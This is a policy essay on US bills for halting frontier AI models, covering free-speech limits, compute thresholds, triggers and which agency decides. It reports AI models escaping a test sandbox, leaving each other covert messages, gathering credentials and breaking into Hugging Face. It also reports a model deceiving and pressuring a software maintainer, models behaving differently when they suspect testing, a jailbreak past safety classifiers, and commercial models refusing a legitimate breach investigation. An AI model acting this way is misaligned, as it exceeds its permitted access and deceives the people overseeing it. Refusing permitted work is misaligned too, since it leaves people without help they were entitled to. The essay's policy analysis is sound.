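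Rozenshtein accepts that a ban on sharing weights could violate users' rights if it kept them from using a model. He notes that the government couldn't ban a video game, even though the program file is not speech. He thinks this rarely matters for weights, because most people use hosted models and never need a copy. But that reasoning doesn't apply to an order shutting down a hosted model, which takes away the access he says most people rely on.

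The best speech objection to the June export controls or an order under the Kill Switch Act therefore concerns users' rights more than the company's. The Cato Institute made the related argument that creative use of export controls can affect free speech and access to information far more than official pressure against particular kinds of speech. The strength of the objection would depend largely on what else people could use. Someone who loses one model can usually switch to another that is almost as good, but a moratorium on the whole frontier industry, which the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft would allow in an emergency, could leave people with no comparable alternative.

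### Stopping speech or stopping conduct

Supporters of a halt power can reply that they want to stop a model's actions, regardless of the content of its output. If a court agreed, the government would usually need only a reasonable basis for the law. Otherwise the court would apply one of several stricter tests, depending on how directly the law restricts speech.

A law that limits speech without regard to its subject, such as a ban on loudspeakers at night, must pass intermediate scrutiny. The government must show that the law serves an important purpose, is closely connected to that purpose and leaves people other ways to communicate. A law aimed at particular subjects or opinions must pass strict scrutiny, which most laws fail. Its purpose must be compelling, and it must restrict little more speech than that purpose requires.

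The government faces the hardest test when it tries to stop a particular publication. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a secret history of the Vietnam War because the government hadn't met its heavy burden of justifying a ban. Under the test associated with that case, officials must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Courts are more willing to accept a licensing system if it has safeguards like those in *Freedman*.

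If officials halted a model from Halden, the invented company, because it had copied itself onto a customer's servers, a court would probably apply intermediate scrutiny at most, since they would be reacting to something the model did. Strict scrutiny would be more likely if they halted it for explaining how to make a virus, because they would be objecting to the content of its answers. The two cases can be hard to separate, because a language model acts largely by producing text and most safety tests examine that text.

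Mark and Scher think the government could pass even strict scrutiny in the virus case. They cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid a nonprofit from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to two designated terrorist groups, without proof that either was about to attack the United States. They are less confident about loss of control, which would face an easier test but is less familiar to judges than the virus danger, and which some may find too abstract. Mark and Scher wrote before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, a real incident that government lawyers could cite.

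Testing can also affect speech indirectly. Safety training sometimes changes a model's political slant, so an agency that decides what counts as safe might influence answers on unrelated subjects. Congress could limit this by listing a few specific dangers that officials may test for, as Mitt Romney's S. 5616 does. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's S. 2938 includes the "erosion of civil liberties" among the incidents to test for. This gives officials a much vaguer subject to judge, even though it sounds protective, but the bill wouldn't let them block a release because of the results.

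### Would the bills pass the *Freedman* test?

CDT advised the government that rules applied after publication are easier to defend than a license beforehand. If officials insist on a license, CDT wants clear criteria, time limits and prompt court review. The current proposals vary widely on the safeguards that the encryption rules lacked:

| Rules or proposal | Time limit | Court review | Who must go to court |
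|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s encryption licenses | 90 days, or none after referral to the president | Barred | Nobody could |
| S. 5616 | 90 days for each review | None stated | The company |
| S. 2938 | None | None stated | The company |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None on an order | Available from the first day | The company |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | 45 days for a provisional order | After a final order, except for challenges to the law itself | The company |
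| Anthropic's October draft | Not reported | Before any halt | The government |

A company could probably still challenge a decision under S. 5616 or S. 2938 through the general law on suing federal agencies, but neither bill guarantees a quick ruling. If the Commerce Department refused to let a company publish its model's weights, a wait of many months for a ruling would be hard to reconcile with *Freedman v. Maryland*, which requires prompt judicial review when the government blocks speech in advance.

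Congress could answer much of the objection by requiring officials to seek a court's approval within a few days of blocking the publication of weights. The block could stay in force during those days, so the government could still stop Halden from putting a dangerous model online. None of the introduced bills in the table contains such a clause. Anthropic's draft makes the government go to court before it can block publication, but also makes it prove that catastrophe is imminent, which the First Amendment may not require for a licensing system.

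The Kill Switch Act is less open to these objections because it applies after release and, according to Ted Lieu, doesn't affect open-weight models as written. It also exempts organizations that offer a model only for personal, academic or noncommercial use, and CDT says courts are more likely to uphold restrictions on commercial speakers. The June discussion draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan avoided the licensing problem because, as IAPP's *A View from DC* explained, it gave no federal agency a veto.

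Even a duty to disclose information raises speech questions. CDT warned that courts might see compulsory disclosure before publication as an informal prior restraint, though they might also accept it as a way to warn officials of serious risks. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) identifies California as an early test of whether states can make AI companies disclose information at all.

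### Customer checks and hardware reporting

To enforce limits on training, officials need to know who has enough computing power. S. 5616 would therefore make sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing services check their foreign customers. Sellers would have to collect each customer's name, internet address and ownership, and record where the customer will use the product. They would also have to keep this information for as long as the Commerce Department requires and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

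The bill counts anyone in the United States, including a foreign student, as a "United States person," so the checks officially apply only to customers abroad. But a cloud company can't tell who is abroad without checking, so a cautious one might ask every customer for identification. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when it cut off all users because it couldn't separate foreign users from Americans.

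S. 5616's hardware reporting is much less intrusive, because owners of very large data centers would report only their names and the facilities' locations. The bill covers sites capable of 10^20 operations a second, which is far beyond any home computer and equals about 100,000 chips running at 10^15 operations a second each.

The Center for AI Policy's Responsible Advanced AI Act would go further by tracking chips and checking the identity of anyone renting computing power. Neil Chilson's complaint about a government registry is therefore stronger against this draft than against S. 5616. Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 would direct the Energy Secretary to propose "automated and continuous monitoring" of AI hardware and cloud computing, but Congress would have to pass another law to require it.

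Officials could learn a lot about ordinary people from a hosted model's records. After an emergency order under the Kill Switch Act, the company must preserve its telemetry, and the government can investigate using telemetry, inspections and subpoenas. A chatbot's records may include what users typed about their health, finances or politics. S. 2938 also lets the Energy Department demand training data, which can contain personal information. Neither bill limits how long officials may keep this material or restricts sharing it with the police.

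S. 5616 would at least require privacy protections for the personal information that chip sellers and cloud companies collect, although the Commerce Department would define them. Congress could add a deadline for deleting personal data and require a warrant before investigators use the data for anything except investigating the AI incident. None of the three bills (S. 5616, S. 2938 and the Kill Switch Act) contains either rule.

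### Classified tests and closed records

The public would learn little from the tests in S. 2938. The bill would classify both the Energy Department's own tests and the independent assessments meant to maintain "transparency and reliability." Developers and Congress would hear about the results, but no clause requires the department to publish anything.

Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how testers got a model to design a virus would help others do the same. But the same secrecy prevents outside scientists from noticing that officials have exaggerated a risk or missed one. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, Daniel Ho of Stanford wants to combine testing before release with incident reports so that the public can also "learn about the technology."

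The Kill Switch Act requires incident reports but keeps much of their content from the public. The House text permanently exempts companies' nonpublic information from open-records laws, with no exception for information of public importance. This exemption doesn't cover what the government writes, so a journalist could still request the Homeland Security Secretary's order, but officials might withhold it under another exemption.

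After the June export controls, for example, Just Security noted that the government had not published its order to Anthropic, its reasons, or its legal basis, which led people to speculate that it was singling the company out. Outsiders could examine Lutnick's legal argument only after Bloomberg published the letter.

A better law would require the government to publish every halt order within a fixed time, with an unclassified summary of the evidence and a way for a judge to review what officials had removed. Neither S. 5616 nor the Kill Switch Act guarantees the public an explanation. S. 5616 would partly meet this standard by requiring its office to explain a prohibition to the developer and give Congress yearly statistics on its reviews. Under the Kill Switch Act, Congress would get a report on each order, and users would learn how the order affected them but not necessarily why the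 government issued it.

### Users who lose their accounts

Under one clause of the Kill Switch Act, companies must be able to suspend any account or "use pattern" that the Homeland Security Secretary identifies as a risk, even if the only risk is a breach of the company's own terms of service. The clause does not itself let the Secretary order suspensions at will, but the bill's emergency power lets the Secretary order proportionate ones after a covered incident. At other times, the Secretary could still give a company a list of accounts, and a company that depends on the government's goodwill might suspend them without an order.

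Terms of service make this more worrying because companies write them for their own reasons and can forbid legal activities. Suppose Halden's terms ban political campaigning, and a volunteer uses the model to write leaflets criticizing the administration. She has broken no law, but the Secretary could identify her account as a risk under the clause. A "use pattern" could also cover thousands of people who ask about the same subject.

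The bill gives those people no stated way to appeal. Only the company may ask the Secretary to reconsider an emergency order or challenge it in the appeals court in Washington, and Halden has little reason to hire lawyers over one volunteer's account. She might be able to sue the government for violating her right to free speech, but she would first have to find out that officials were involved. The duty to notify users applies only under an emergency order, and only "to the extent practicable."

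Targeted suspensions are useful because cutting off the accounts of a criminal group that is misusing a model does much less damage than shutting the model down for everyone. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran could keep that benefit by deleting the reference to terms of service and limiting the Secretary's role to accounts connected with a covered incident or a serious crime. They could also require the government to tell suspended users that it was involved, give them its reasons unless a judge agrees to a delay, and let them appeal within days to someone outside the department. The July text of the Kill Switch Act contains none of these protections, and S. 5616 and S. 2938 offer no wording to copy because neither has a clause on suspending users.

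## Whether the triggers would cover the cases that matter

The civil-liberties objections concern halt powers that reach too far, but a halt power can also fail to cover a dangerous model. Which of these happens depends largely on the trigger and how its terms are defined.

The table compares four introduced bills with the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft. The FRONTIER Act row describes the bill as introduced in July 2026.

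| Proposal | Covered developers | Threshold | Trigger for a halt | Training | Internal use | Open-weight release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | Any developer of a covered model | 10^26 operations | A review finds insufficiently mitigated weapons or cyber risks | No | No | Yes, before release |
| S. 2938 | Any developer of a covered system | 10^26 operations | The developer doesn't take part in testing | Testing only | Testing only | Only if the developer doesn't take part |
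| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies that offer the technology to others and earn $500 million a year from it | $100 million of computing | A covered incident has occurred | Unclear | Unclear | No, according to Ted Lieu |
| FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Any developer above the threshold | 10^26 operations | An imminent catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, but not copies in strangers' hands |
| Responsible Advanced AI Act | Any developer of a high-concern system | Dangerous capability or frontier status | No permit, or an emergency | Yes | Yes | Yes, before release |

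### What the thresholds mean in practice

S. 5616 uses two numbers. A model is covered above 10^26 operations, and a data center must report to the government if it can perform 10^20 operations a second. No data center runs at its theoretical maximum, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If one at the reporting line ran at 40% of its maximum, it would reach the model threshold in about a month:

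10^26 ÷ (0.4 × 10^20) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The reporting rule therefore applies to sites large enough to train a covered model in about a month. A company with a data center half that size could train the same model in 58 days without reporting the site, though it would still have to evaluate the model before releasing it.

The Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold is harder to convert because it depends on the price of computing. Suppose a cloud company charges $2.50 an hour for a chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, and the developer gets 40% of that. Then $100 million buys 40 million hours on such a chip, and each hour yields 1.44 × 10^18 operations. The total is about 5.8 × 10^25, so at this price the act would cover somewhat smaller models than the other bills. The threshold rises as prices fall:

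| Price per chip-hour | Operations that $100 million buys | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| $5.00 | 2.9 × 10^25 | 29% |
| $2.50 | 5.8 × 10^25 | 58% |
| $1.25 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 115% |
| $0.25 | 5.8 × 10^26 | 576% |

If the price started at $2.50 and halved every two years, the dollar threshold would correspond to more than 10^26 operations after about 19 months and more than 10^27 after about eight years.

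The House bill lets the Homeland Security Secretary determine the "prevailing market price" of computing, which would mean choosing between list prices and the discounted prices that large customers pay. The bill also doesn't specify which date's prices to use. If a model took $110 million of computing to build in 2026 but would cost only $90 million at 2027 prices, its developer could argue that the law no longer covered it. However, the bill counts computing used to develop a system, which might include failed runs and experiments, while the FRONTIER Act counts only the original training run and later modifications.

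The bills also differ on who can change the threshold. CISA could move the Kill Switch Act's threshold in either direction, but Commerce could only raise the FRONTIER Act's. Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it. The Commerce Secretary could only recommend changes to S. 5616's definition. If developers learned to train dangerous models with 10^25 operations, only the Kill Switch Act would let officials lower the threshold to cover them without going back to Congress.

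### OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and had tried to isolate the test from the internet, but the models got out. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models searched for the test's answers, inferred that Hugging Face might have them, and broke into the company's systems.

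A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part and copied some of Hugging Face's private test data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16, before it knew whose models were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the models it hosts for the public, and it informed law enforcement. OpenAI linked the break-in to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day.

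Much earlier, during training runs in May, copies of OpenAI's research models that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving each other messages on an internal server, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On May 26, one of them got onto the internet without permission.

Politico reported that Lieu cited the hack as a reason to pass the Kill Switch Act, but it is not clear that the act would have let the government respond to the hack.

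OpenAI's simplest defense would be that its models were taking a test, and the bill covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing." The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment," and OpenAI had lost control of the environment. Nobody at Hugging Face had agreed to a test, so the models' break-in there was real.

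The government's answer is sensible, but the wording gives OpenAI a good reply. The bill doesn't define "other structured testing." If red-teaming is structured testing in a controlled environment, the other kinds presumably include structured testing in an uncontrolled one. OpenAI's evaluation was certainly structured, with 898 set tasks and an automatic grader. A judge who wanted to cover the break-in would have to find that the test ended when the models entered somebody else's computers. That is a reasonable reading of "outside of," but the text doesn't require it.

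The government would do better to rely on what happened in May and June. Training isn't obviously a form of testing, and the models were already getting around limits on internet access and communication. Getting around those limits is close to one of the bill's examples of loss of control, in which a model alters safety restrictions without authorization.

OpenAI might also argue, less convincingly, that this was not a loss-of-control scenario, because the bill's definition requires a model to pursue a goal that its developer did not intend. OpenAI wanted its models to solve the test and described them as pursuing "a rather narrow testing goal," so on this argument only their methods were unintended. But OpenAI also found that some copies had stopped working on their own tasks and were collecting credentials and access for the group, which nobody had asked them to do. The bill's examples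 of loss of control are also mostly about methods, such as disabling a monitor.

The bill also doesn't make clear whether each model has to meet the conditions on outside access and revenue by itself. If so, the Secretary could not have issued an order about the research model, which nobody outside OpenAI could use and which presumably earned nothing. The Secretary perhaps could not have issued one about GPT-5.6 Sol either, because it had no revenue in 2025.

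Alternatively, OpenAI could be covered because of its products as a whole, and an order could then reach any sufficiently large model it runs. The research model probably cost enough to qualify, since OpenAI described it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. This reading fits the bill better, because otherwise the law would not cover a company's newest models. But the Secretary could use the act against the model mainly responsible only after winning both this argument and the one about testing.

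Lieu and Nathaniel Moran could fix both problems with short amendments. One would end the testing exclusion as soon as a model affects a system whose owner hasn't agreed to the test. The other would cover every large model that a covered company operates, whether or not the company sells access to it.

### When did OpenAI know?

Even if the bill covered the incident, the government might have heard about it too late. A company would have 15 days to report after it "becomes aware" of an incident, and people at OpenAI knew different things. A security tool raised an alert on June 27, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Staff traced the alert to models using the improvised message board to move through the network, but decided the evaluation could continue. OpenAI says the leaders who handled a related outage on July 5 didn't know about the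 message board.

The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting period starts when a developer learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that a reportable incident has occurred. This makes it harder for a company to excuse a late report by arguing that its staff had the facts but didn't understand them.

| If the deadline started on | Kill Switch Act report due | FRONTIER Act report due |
|---|---|---|
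| June 27, when staff traced the alert | July 12 | June 30 |
| July 20, when OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face | August 4 | July 23 |

The models found Hugging Face credentials on July 10 and were running commands on its servers by July 11. Only a FRONTIER Act report based on the June alert would have reached the government before then. That would also have required OpenAI to recognize the June activity as a "loss of control," a term the Act doesn't define.

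### Would the FRONTIER Act have allowed an order?

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act avoids the Kill Switch Act's two main problems. It has no exclusion for tests, and it expressly covers development and internal use, so it would apply to the research model.

It is harder to say whether the model presented a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face reported no harm close to that scale. However, the definition covers what a model may do next, including cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The Commerce Secretary could argue that a model able to break into Hugging Face might do far more damage to a bank or a power company.

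Under the House text, the Secretary need not stop a model completely, because an order can apply to particular uses or depend on whether the developer has specified safeguards. Commerce could, for example, have let OpenAI keep studying the research model but forbidden further cyberattack tests until it had a more secure environment. Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it took stronger steps itself, locking away the model's weights and delaying some of its training runs.

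Representative Erin Houchin, a cosponsor, cited the escape as a reason for the bill in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. But the July text does little to prevent another escape. It requires a developer's safety framework to address issues including weight theft and incident response, but not keeping a model inside its test environment. Kelley reported that Suhas Subramanyam requested containment language in August, which could fill that gap.

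S. 5616 would not have covered the research model, because its review starts only when a developer wants to deploy a model. The bill would also require developers to test their models for cyber risks, and the Hugging Face incident began during such a test. A law that requires companies to run dangerous tests should also set rules for containing those tests.

### The bypass of Fable 5's safeguards

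The jailbreak by Amazon's researchers that led to the June export controls was a different kind of failure. The Kill Switch Act probably wouldn't have authorized the June order, even though Lieu's office presented the act as a better legal basis for such cases than export law.

Fable 5 did what its users asked. As far as anyone has reported, it didn't hide anything, resist a shutdown or cause serious damage. Officials could argue that it broke Anthropic's rules in a "high-stakes context," another of the bill's examples of loss of control. But separate classifiers were supposed to enforce those rules, and the researchers bypassed the classifiers. The researchers were also looking for flaws, so their work may count as red-teaming.

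The Kill Switch Act is about companies losing control of their models, whereas a jailbreak lets a user control a model in a way the company tried to prevent. Congress could add misuse to the list of covered incidents, but it would need to limit the addition to serious cases, since people jailbreak models all the time.

Soon after the shutdown, the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the incident clearly showed the need to address such national security risks in a "transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way." The FRONTIER Act comes closer to addressing a jailbreak in this way, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes helping someone develop a cyber weapon.

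Anthropic would have had two arguments against an order under the FRONTIER Act. The first is that help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available," and older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5 could write the same exploit code. But the definition's exception for publicly accessible information applies only if the information is available from a source "other than a foundation model." The sponsors apparently didn't want companies to excuse one model by pointing to another. The two clauses are hard to reconcile, and a court would have to decide whether help from an older model counts as publicly available.

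The second argument is stronger. The government would have had to show a material risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and Anthropic maintained that the vulnerabilities were minor. On the public evidence, Anthropic should have won. But a provisional order could have kept Fable 5 offline for up to 45 days, two and a half times as long as the June controls lasted, before a court considered that evidence.

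S. 5616 would have given officials a chance to find the weakness before Anthropic released the model on June 9. The bill has no clear procedure for a flaw found three days after release, because officials can issue a prohibition only after a review, and a review can come only after the developer gives notice that it wants to deploy.

### Claude Mythos 5 in a British test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, tested Anthropic's Mythos 5 with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

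The Kill Switch Act's testing exclusion fits this case better than it fits the OpenAI incident, because the institute had given the model internet access and the model didn't have to break out of anything. But the software project's maintainer was still a real target who hadn't agreed to take part. The amendment suggested for the OpenAI incident would cover both cases, because it depends on who was affected, not on how the testers set up the environment.

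A trigger could cover the incident without justifying a shutdown. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to selected organizations that used it to fix software, and a tester had removed safeguards that would normally apply. An order cutting off all those organizations would be hard to defend as "proportionate." The Secretary might instead require Anthropic to make sure outside testers can't reach real targets.

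The FRONTIER Act would also give officials little basis for an order, because nothing suggests that the attack threatened damage on the scale the act requires. The act may not even require anyone to report the attack. One kind of reportable incident involves a model using deceptive techniques against its own developer, but Mythos 5 deceived a stranger.

Excluding test results from a shutdown trigger makes sense because developers learn about dangerous behavior by trying to provoke it. If any alarming result could take a product offline, they would have a reason to run easier tests, and they might also deny access to outside testers.

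But a test can reveal something true about how a model will behave elsewhere. When the institute replayed its scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked no less often, although it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it's hard to know how much their behavior had improved. If officials had to ignore all such results, they would lose some of the best evidence available.

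A better rule would require companies to report serious test results but would not let a result trigger an emergency shutdown unless the model had affected someone outside the test. Officials could still use the results to ask for a corrective order. New York's law already partly makes this distinction, excluding deception only when it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

### A model that never leaves the company

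Suppose Halden, the invented company, builds a model that is very good at AI research and decides not to release it. Its engineers use thousands of copies to design experiments and write training software. Halden finishes its next model in two months instead of six.

There are good reasons for a halt power to cover this model. Thieves could steal it, it could make mistakes that no outsider would notice, and each generation might leave Halden with less time to test the next. Internal models can also affect the public. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that on July 20, the day before OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face break-in, the company disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model. That model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a website where programmers share code.

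Still, none of the four introduced bills would let officials halt Halden's model merely because it speeds up research. S. 5616 doesn't apply until Halden wants to deploy the model. Under S. 2938, the Energy Department could test it and tell Congress about its "automated AI development capabilities," but could not stop Halden from using it. The Kill Switch Act applies only if Halden's other products make it a covered company, and even then only after an incident.

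Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act clearly covers internal use, but the Secretary can act only if the trigger is met, and the bill doesn't recognize faster research as a source of catastrophic risk. The Secretary therefore couldn't stop Halden unless the model began hiding its changes from the company's engineers and this created a risk of disaster, or the model became able to help with a biological weapon.

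The FRONTIER Act would at least give officials some information. A company of Halden's size would normally have to send Commerce a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use. Its outside evaluator would have to refer any imminent catastrophic risk it found to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. But a company that finishes a new model in two months could start and complete one between quarterly summaries.

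The Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft goes further, since it would require Halden to get permits to train the model and keep its weights. Amodei's proposal, a wait before using a much stronger model to build the next one, is aimed most directly at this case.

Making faster AI research a trigger for a shutdown would be a mistaken way to fix the gap, because the leading companies already use models to write much of their code and nearly every new model would qualify. Officials would need something more specific, such as evidence that Halden's staff no longer review most changes to its training software, or that its monitoring misses sabotage planted by its own testers. Triggers like these would measure a loss of human control and would not stop a company just for having good tools.

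### A model people have already downloaded

Suppose Halden publishes a model's weights, 50,000 people download them, and scientists then discover that the model can guide someone through making a virus.

The Kill Switch Act would give officials little help with open-weight models. It covers companies that offer a model through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism." Publishing a model's weights isn't very similar to running a service, which supports Lieu's view that the bill doesn't affect such models.

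The FRONTIER Act covers publication, and the Secretary could order Halden to take down the files. The order would also apply to modified versions of the model and to later models trained largely on its outputs or weights, but it would bind only Halden, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act "in concert or participation" with them. A cloud company that hosts the model in partnership with Halden might be bound, but a stranger who downloaded the weights last month would not be and could still publish a modified version.

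Congress could make it illegal for anyone to run the model, but to enforce the ban, officials would have to find 50,000 people, many of them abroad. The trigger therefore has to apply before the model is published. S. 5616 would allow that, apart from its gap on releases during a review. The FRONTIER Act would also allow it if officials already knew about the danger. But the Act would let Halden wait until the release to publish its risk assessment, which would give the government little or no warning.

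A ban on publication would also deprive defenders of useful models. When Hugging Face tried to analyze the July break-in, the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face completed the work with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Running it on the company's own machines also kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. A review limited to how a model helps attackers would not account for this benefit.

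### Broad triggers and narrow ones

A trigger broad enough to cover every serious case will also cover ordinary malfunctions. S. 2938 has the broadest definition of the four introduced bills. Its "adverse AI incident" includes any loss-of-control scenario, which can mean a system simply behaving "contrary to its instruction." A chatbot that answers in English after a user asks for French might qualify. The definition also includes threats to critical infrastructure, significant harm to competition or labor markets, and attempts to cause any of the listed events.

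This matters little in S. 2938, because the bill uses the definition to set what the Energy Department tests for, which is the likelihood that a system will be involved in an adverse AI incident. Meeting the definition doesn't authorize an order. The OpenAI break-in would clearly count as an adverse AI incident, but the bill would not have let the department stop the models in response. The deployment ban would apply only if OpenAI had refused to take part in the program or hand over information.

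The same breadth would be a serious problem in an emergency power. The Kill Switch Act's definition of loss of control is narrower, but it still requires only an unintended goal and sets no minimum level of harm. If 1,000 minor faults a year met that definition, and officials wrongly ordered a full shutdown in one case out of 200, there would be five mistaken shutdowns a year. If each lasted 45 days and cost $900 million, the figure used earlier for a shutdown of Halden's model, together they would cost $4.5 billion a year.

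A narrow trigger that avoided all five mistakes but missed one serious failure every ten years would be the better choice only if that failure cost less than $45 billion. A cyberattack might well cost less than that, while an engineered outbreak could cost far more. The case for a broad trigger is therefore much stronger for dangers such as engineered outbreaks than for dangers such as cyberattacks.

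The number of false alarms matters just as much, and incident reports could help measure it. A broad trigger would look better if the reports showed that serious failures usually follow smaller ones that officials could recognize in time. In the OpenAI incident, for example, the models first reached the internet without permission on May 26, 45 days before they found the Hugging Face credentials. But the pattern is easier to see now than it was in June, when OpenAI's own staff let the evaluation continue. A narrow trigger would look better if companies reported hundreds of similar escapes that led to nothing.

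Congress can require the reports before it has that evidence. Reports should have a much broader trigger than shutdowns, because a mistaken shutdown can cost a company's customers hundreds of millions of dollars, while a mistaken report only means some paperwork for the company. The FRONTIER Act requires reports of critical safety incidents but reserves emergency orders for imminent catastrophic risks. The Kill Switch Act uses one list of incidents for both reports and orders, and relies on the Secretary to keep each order proportionate. Lieu and Moran could keep their broad list for reports and corrective orders, and allow a full shutdown only when a model has caused serious harm, is likely to cause it soon, or is acting outside its developer's control on other people's systems.

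## Which body should hold the power

Even with a carefully worded trigger, much depends on who applies it. The proposed decision-makers differ widely in how well they understand frontier models but, except for judges, much less in how far a president could influence them.

### The candidates

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to the Homeland Security Secretary, acting through the director of CISA. CISA helps companies defend their networks and respond to attacks, which is probably why the sponsors chose it for a bill about incidents. But it has little experience of testing AI models, and it lost nearly a third of its workforce in 2025. The House text authorizes no money or staff for the new work.

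Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department to run the testing program in S. 2938. The department's national laboratories employ tens of thousands of people and can run classified tests, so they are the best place to find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Their expertise in judging whether a company has lost control of its model is less obvious. S. 2938 wouldn't let the Energy Secretary stop a model because of its test results, so the sponsors never had to explain why the department should make that decision.

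Most of the other proposals favor Commerce, which already has a testing center, CAISI, and an enforcement office, BIS, that has taken models offline. Congressional politics may also have helped Commerce. As Stan noted, Ted Cruz's Senate committee oversees the department and its AI safety researchers, so it would supervise the office it created. Mitt Romney's S. 5616 would fund and staff its review office at Commerce. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would not, though Lori Trahan's November revision would at least create an Office of AI Security.

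A new agency, like the one in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 draft, would have only one job and special hiring rules. But it would start with no staff and might need years to match CAISI's experience.

Anthropic's October draft would leave the decision to a court. Judges have no testing staff and would depend on experts hired by the two sides. Their advantage is that the president, who appoints them with the Senate's consent, can't dismiss them. But the government lawyers who would have to bring the case answer to an attorney general whom the president can dismiss.

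The president can also dismiss the secretaries of Homeland Security, Energy, and Commerce. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Homeland Security told its staff to block them, the Energy Department's nuclear security agency issued stop-work orders, and several Commerce offices removed the products, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The choice of department would affect the quality of the decisions but do little to protect them from a president's wishes.

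### The Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic

Trump's order followed a dispute over how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms prohibited the Pentagon from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that Congress had written surveillance law before AI changed what surveillance could do.

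On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label the company a supply-chain risk, which would treat Claude as too dangerous to use. He might instead treat Claude as essential and use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply it without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day Trump issued his order, calling Anthropic an "out-of-control, Radical Left AI company." About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to stop all business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

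Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that Anthropic was the first American company to be designated a supply chain risk. Hegseth used two procurement laws that let officials exclude risky suppliers from sensitive government systems. Anthropic received formal notice on March 4. That same day, Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

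### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, because challenges under one of the laws must go to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In the California case, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled most of them unlawful on August 27. She found that officials had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticizing them and had punished the company without giving it a chance to respond. Michael's memo supported the retaliation finding, because it argued that the risk grew as Anthropic behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press."

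Michael's main technical claim in the memo, that Anthropic could disable Claude during a military operation, also proved wrong. Anthropic showed, and the government didn't dispute, that the company can't access, change or shut down a model the Pentagon has installed. Government lawyers then argued that they couldn't trust Anthropic's future models, while conceding that its technology was no riskier than any other company's.

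Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, objected in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when a vendor reserves control over lawful uses. This is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another vendor, which Lin agreed it could do. It doesn't explain why a contractor had to stop using Claude for its civilian customers.

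On September 25, the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's other designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law in that case defines risk more broadly. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an account on a small news site. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Neomi Rao, held that good intentions were no defense. Even if Anthropic has no remote off switch, it shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would eventually need new versions.

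Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deception and sabotage, and thought a company openly enforcing its terms was doing neither. She also warned that any company replacing Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same designation. Trump appointed both judges in the majority and George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so all three were Republican appointees.

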